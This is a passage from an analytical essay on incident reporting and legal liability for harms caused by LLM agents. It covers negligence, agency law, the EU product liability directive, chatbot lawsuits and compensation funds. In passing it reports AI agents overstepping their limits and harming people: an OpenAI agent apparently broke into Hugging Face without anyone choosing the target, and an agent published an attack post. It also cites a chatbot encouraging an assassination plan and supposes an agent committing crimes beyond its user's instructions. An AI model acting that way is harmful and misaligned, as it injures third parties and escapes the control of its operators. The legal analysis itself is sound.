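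An accurate history of prompts would still leave out changes to the model. The Decoder describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company might have retrained the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way. Publishing a version number for the weights with each prompt would at least let outsiders see whether the prompt or the weights had changed.

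Incident reports matter because they give people outside a company information that its staff already have. OpenAI publicly disclosed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. It argued that the episode resembled others it had disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting these incidents. Since the company would still choose what to report, outsiders could not tell whether a month with few reports had few incidents.

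Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants the law to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents then did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These records would help to distinguish a bad instruction from bad behaviour that nobody requested, which was impossible with MJ Rathbun's public log. But publishing them in full might expose customers' data or teach others how to carry out an attack, so it would be safer to give the details to an investigator with the kind of access METR proposes and publish a summary.

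An incident report can be useful even if it doesn't establish the cause. In *Report 6893* (2026), the AI Incident Database files one of Shambaugh's posts under an incident in which, according to its title, the agent "allegedly" published the attack. The entry does not identify the operator or explain why the model wrote what it did. But anyone who now gives an agent a blog and tells it not to ask permission can read what happened when someone did this before.

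## Legal liability when the cause cannot be proved

A court has to decide a case even if nobody finds out why a model did what it did. The person seeking compensation normally has to prove each part of the claim, so missing evidence helps the company being sued. Lawmakers can change this by reducing what that person must prove, or by making the company prove something instead.

Suppose a company sells an LLM agent, built on another developer's model, that controls home heating. One freezing night the agent switches the heating off, and an elderly resident goes to hospital with hypothermia. The log contains the command but no reason for it, and nobody can reproduce the fault.

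### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the resident must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her illness, and that she suffered harm. Opacity makes carelessness and causation hard to prove. Hilbert points out that a claimant must show what the defendant should have done differently. Linking one design choice in a huge network to one harmful output takes expertise, money and ideally access to the company's systems.

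She may need none of this for a claim against the heating company, because a few lines of ordinary software could have blocked any command to turn off the heating in freezing weather, whatever the model produced. A claim against the developer would require her to describe a better way of training the model and show that it would have prevented this command, which probably nobody can do.

In English-speaking countries, she usually has to show only that the carelessness probably caused her illness, meaning a chance of more than half. Suppose the harm happens with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> if the company is careless and *p*<sub>0</sub> if it is careful. If carelessness never prevents any cases, the share of cases it causes is

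(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ *p*<sub>1</sub>,

which is more than half only if carelessness more than doubles the risk. If leaving out a safeguard raises the number of injured people from 2 to 3 per million homes, it causes a third of the injuries, but all three people lose, because the safeguard probably would not have helped any one of them. If it raises the number from 1 to 9, all nine can win, including the one who would have been injured anyway. Courts also disagree about whether statistics alone are enough. A developer could therefore take a series of shortcuts that each raise a risk by 50 per cent and never owe anyone money.

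Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks that US courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to make its developers pay regardless of fault. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and people are still working out what counts as reasonable practice. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

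In a US product liability claim, the resident can challenge the product's design or its warnings. To challenge the design, she usually has to point to a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. This suits LLMs better than searching the network for the faulty step, because an expert can run the product with and without a safeguard and compare the results. *Agentic AI Part II*, a post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, also predicts claims that companies failed to warn customers about what an agent might do. But traditional product liability focuses on defects that existed at the time of sale, and Hilbert notes that this fits badly when people can alter a model's safeguards after the sale.

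Agency law makes a principal, such as an employer, liable for what an agent does within the scope of its work. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that courts should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable if its human writers publish false summaries, and Schneier argues that it should still be liable if it uses software instead. A model's opacity matters least under this approach, since an employer can be held liable without anyone explaining what went on in an employee's brain.

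Agency law less clearly reaches the developer, which trained the model but did not give it this job. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also considers the remaining gaps in liability especially serious for developers. A case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, may extend the law partway to developers. According to PYMNTS, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it, so Workday could be directly liable. Permission to proceed only gives the claimants a chance to prove their case, although Hilbert writes that Workday was held liable.

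### Judging conduct without a state of mind

An employer normally pays because an employee was careless, and it is odd to call a heating agent careless. To avoid this problem, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards of behaviour, which it already applies to people. A driver who sincerely believes he is being careful is still negligent if a careful driver would have slowed down. The law can also presume that someone intends the foreseeable consequences of an act, or impose liability regardless of how much care they took. Ayres and Balkin apply these standards to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the system, and do not propose making the software itself liable.

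Under an objective standard, most injury claims can be decided without settling whether a model has intentions. The standard would make a bigger difference where liability depends on state of mind. In the US, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If an LLM wrote the statement, nobody at the company may have seen it. Under an objective standard, a court would instead consider whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent such statements.

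Criminal law is harder to adapt, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an LLM agent that goes beyond its user's lawful instructions and commits a crime by hiring people online to do the physical work. If the workers don't know they are taking part in a crime, the law may treat them as innocent agents of whoever is using them, which would normally be a guilty human but in this case is a piece of software.

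Krook discusses a case in which a chatbot encouraged a crime. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later found him in royal grounds with a crossbow and arrested him, and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. In English law, someone who intends to encourage a crime can become an accessory by saying a few encouraging words. Krook thinks a human who had written the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty. But no human had written them, and the judge did not focus on the liability of the company behind the app.

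*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main US hacking law also requires proof of intent. This is a problem in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target. Even if the formal tests of intention described earlier showed that an agent broke in on purpose, they would not help a prosecutor, because the law needs a defendant who can have a guilty mind.

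Krook proposes new criminal offences for users and developers. Users would commit a crime if they knowingly bypassed a model's safeguards, and would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public. Recklessness, which Krook also considers, seems a fairer basis for punishing users, because it covers someone who knew the danger and ran the agent anyway. Strict liability could give a careful person a criminal record, which is much harder to justify than making them pay compensation.

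### The European directive, step by step

The European Union has dealt with the problem of proof more directly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but can get help with each link in the argument. The resident's claim against the heating company would go like this:

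1. She shows that the agent is a product. Software counts, whether she installed it or used it over the internet. Free and open-source software that people share non-commercially does not, but a company that builds it into a commercial product answers for its defects.
2. She identifies a manufacturer. This can be the company that developed the product or one that sells it under its own name. A business that substantially modifies someone else's product also counts. If the developer's model is a defective component, she can claim the full amount from either company, and they can sort out their shares afterwards.
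3. She shows damage of a kind the Directive covers. This includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that she does not use for work.
4. She argues that the agent was defective because it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect.
5. If her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present technical material in a form she can understand.
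6. If she still can't prove the defect or the link, she asks the court to presume it.
7. The company can challenge the presumption or try to prove one of the listed defences.

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer also can't make a dangerous product safe just by listing everything that might go wrong, so a notice saying that the heating agent sometimes makes mistakes would not be enough.

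### What the court can presume

A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. Turning off the heating on a freezing night seems nearly as obvious a malfunction. Once the resident has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her illness if such a defect typically causes this kind of harm. She could win even though nobody knows why the agent sent the command.

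Many failures are less obvious. Suppose the agent had lowered the temperature by only three degrees and the resident already had a heart condition. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity. It adds that she need not explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. Judges will have to decide what degree of likelihood is enough, and she may still need an expert to persuade them.

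European courts had already moved in this direction. Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient's pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the device itself was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence in a vaccine case, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker reasoning fits LLMs well because every customer of the same version gets the same weights, although different system prompts could make one customer's product safer than another's.

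The disclosure rule covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never recorded the run can't be said to withhold the record. The preamble partly addresses this gap by treating a product as presumptively defective if it lacks logging, but only where the law requires that logging.

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants, and requires their providers to report serious incidents. Both duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a simplification package has delayed a core part of the Act. In negotiations over the package, Parliament and the member states both backed December 2027 as the new date for most high-risk systems, and August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. Developers of new general-purpose models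 that pose systemic risks have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025. A home heating agent might fall into neither category, and then a missing log would not trigger the presumption.

Even so, the company has a good reason to keep a log. If the log shows that the resident or a power cut switched the heating off, the company can rebut the presumption without explaining anything about the network.

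### Defences and gaps

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Its liability isn't reduced because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm, but it can be reduced if the injured person was at fault, for example by neglecting to install an update. The company can't use its terms and conditions to exclude liability to the resident.

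The most important defence for opaque models is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew. If another surprise like emergent misalignment occurred, the company may not be to blame for failing to expect it, but it might still be liable because a few questions on unrelated subjects would have revealed the problem. Member states can remove this defence for certain kinds of product if they have a good public-interest reason.

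The Directive would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. Under its preamble, purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability on their own, though claimants can still use other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear the losses their AI agent causes. Under the Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand must pay for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. Hugging Face could not have used the Directive either, because only natural persons can claim.

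The Directive is also unclear about bad advice. Its preamble says that information is not a product, and excludes the content of files such as e-books. If a chatbot tells a patient to combine two medicines that are dangerous together, the developer can argue that the harm came from information. The patient can answer that software generated this information for them personally, and that the software was defective. The patient's argument is better, because otherwise developers could avoid liability under the Directive whenever an LLM did harm in words, but no court is bound to accept it yet.

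In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. The directive would have eased requirements of proof and let courts request evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. It could have helped people whose losses fall outside the product rules. The Commission gave up because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports, and formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. One parliamentary committee had called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

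In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But safety rules do not by themselves compensate anyone, and Stanciuc notes that parts of the AI Act are not yet in force.

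The product rules may take effect late too, because each country has to put them into national law. Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. People normally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so Austrians may have to rely on the old law for a while.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

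In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot character, took his own life. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of it. As Hilbert reports, she was not yet willing to count the chatbot's output as speech, and she treated the chatbot as a product for the claims about its design. She also kept Google in the case because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

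Conway's early ruling matters because it let the family criticise the product's design without showing why the model generated any particular sentence. It did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death, and the case will not produce a verdict on either question because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. They claim defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denies causing his death and argues that he misused the product in breach of its terms. The hardest question is whether a safer design, such as one that ended these conversations, would have saved his life. The network's hidden workings matter less because both sides can read the conversations.

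A German court went further in June 2026 when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier reports that the court rejected the argument that users can check the answers for themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court could decide this without knowing how the model had produced the errors. Schneier leaves open whether the ruling will hold, and it would not bind courts elsewhere. When he wrote, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

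Schneier estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of 10 per cent. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number must be lower. Most errors are harmless. But if even a small fraction of 16,000 summaries a second caused harm, it would be expensive for Google to compensate everyone affected.

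### California and the debate in Washington

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's defence would therefore fail quickly there. But the defendant can still deny causing the harm or argue that nobody could have foreseen it, so the law leaves most of the problem of opacity unsolved.

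Srinivasan (2026) points out that AB 316 does not specify how to divide liability when several developers' agents combine without any human authorising it. Suppose the heating agent requests a forecast from another company's weather agent, receives one for the wrong city and turns the heating off. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could let the victim claim full damages from either developer, split liability by fault, or presume that the developer of the agent in charge bears primary responsibility. The presumption would give the resident an obvious defendant, the heating agent's developer. That developer could try to shift the blame to the weather agent's developer, but would need a log of what the two agents exchanged.

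The federal government prefers lawsuits under existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, both think this approach works better. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt existing law is enough, partly because it is unclear whether to blame the company that built a model or the business that used it. In October a White House group told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but such a warning does not give an injured person a right to compensation.

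Two proposals in Congress would change the law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable unless they reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack, and a court would have to decide what is reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. In a case over the Hugging Face break-in, a court applying the senators' bill would first ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, while a court applying Trahan's draft would first ask whether OpenAI's model did the damage.

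### Which rule makes companies investigate

A rule that compensates people does not necessarily encourage anyone to find out what went wrong. The main options differ in this respect:

| Rule | Does the victim need the root cause? | Who pays | Effect on the motive to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Often, or at least a precaution that would have helped | Whoever was careless | Mixed, because the findings may prove carelessness |
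| Strict liability | No, but the victim must link the harm to the system or its defect | Whoever the law names, usually the manufacturer | Good, because preventing a repeat saves money |
| Reversed burden of proof | No, if the conditions for the presumption are met | A company that can't rebut it | Strong, especially for keeping records |
| Compensation fund | Usually not | All contributing companies, or taxpayers | Weak, unless contributions depend on safety |

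Under a fault rule, a company that investigates thoroughly may produce the evidence used against it in court. Remaining ignorant is not a complete defence, because a court can find that the company should have known, but the claimant has to prove that too. The rule also lets companies pay for too little of the harm they cause. If each accident costs victims a million dollars and they can prove their case in only one accident in ten, the company expects to pay 100,000 dollars per accident. It then has no financial reason to spend 200,000 dollars on preventing one, even though that would save victims a million.

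In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability by comparing developing frontier AI to blasting or keeping a tiger. The law makes people pay for harm from such activities even if they took precautions, because the activities are uncommon and can be very dangerous even when done carefully. The comparison works for a company that trains a model with advanced hacking abilities, but it is weaker for an airline whose assistant answers baggage questions, because that is neither uncommon nor especially dangerous.

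Developers object that liability could discourage useful products. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) takes up a debate in which Kevin Frazier argues that different rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while the norms for AI are still developing. A single federal standard would remove the differences between states. The lack of settled norms is a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability, because only negligence depends on those norms. Small companies could struggle under either rule if they can't afford insurance.

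Hilbert proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect. If an AI system causes harm of a foreseeable kind, the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The heating company would probably lose, because it could easily have blocked the command. Unlike the Directive, Hilbert's proposal would not require the resident to first show an obvious malfunction or that a defect was likely. But it would let the company avoid liability by proving both its care and the lack of a reasonable better design, whereas care alone is no defence under the Directive.

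Under a reversed burden of proof, a developer can defend itself without explaining its network by showing test results, comparing its safeguards with the alternatives, and producing a record of the run. It could still reasonably complain that it may be unable to prove its innocence, because it doesn't understand the network much better than the victim does. But if the cause remains unknown, someone has to bear the loss, and it is fairer to choose the company that decided to sell the product. A company that bears the burden is also tempted to stop investigating as soon as it finds an explanation that clears it, so courts would need to let the claimant's experts examine the same records.

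Claimants have the opposite complaint, that even a generous presumption helps only people who can get to court. Hilbert notes that lawsuits take years, and victims still have to show that the system caused the harm. This is especially hard if a person acted on the chatbot's words, as in the suicide cases. A loss of a few hundred dollars also hardly justifies hiring a lawyer and an expert. Collective claims can help with small losses, and Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". But law firms will choose cases that pay, which may not be the ones the public most needs to understand.

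A compensation fund avoids most of these obstacles. Hilbert describes two US models. In one, a tax on every dose of vaccine funds payments for certain injuries. About 60 per cent of these awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. In the other, all nuclear operators must contribute to an insurance pool. Hilbert also points to the US system for cleaning up polluted land, where each contributor to the pollution is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. This system is closer to a reversed burden of proof than to a fund, and would suit a harm to which several developers had contributed.

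A fund would be most useful when there is nobody to sue. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a framework in which three Harvard researchers compare AI systems with animals in medieval English law. New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips, is like a pet whose owner has to answer for it. A dangerous system that nobody owns or controls is like a wolf. Negligence rules, strict liability and presumptions don't help in that case, because they all need a defendant. The Directive allows but does not require member states to use compensation schemes for people who can't recover from anyone.

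The drawback is that a company saves nothing by making its products safer if its contribution stays the same whatever they do. A fund could charge companies more if their systems lead to more claims, as car insurers do with drivers, and more again if they can't produce a log of what their system did. It could also recover the compensation from any company that later turns out to have been negligent, which would give its investigators a reason to keep investigating after the victim had been paid.
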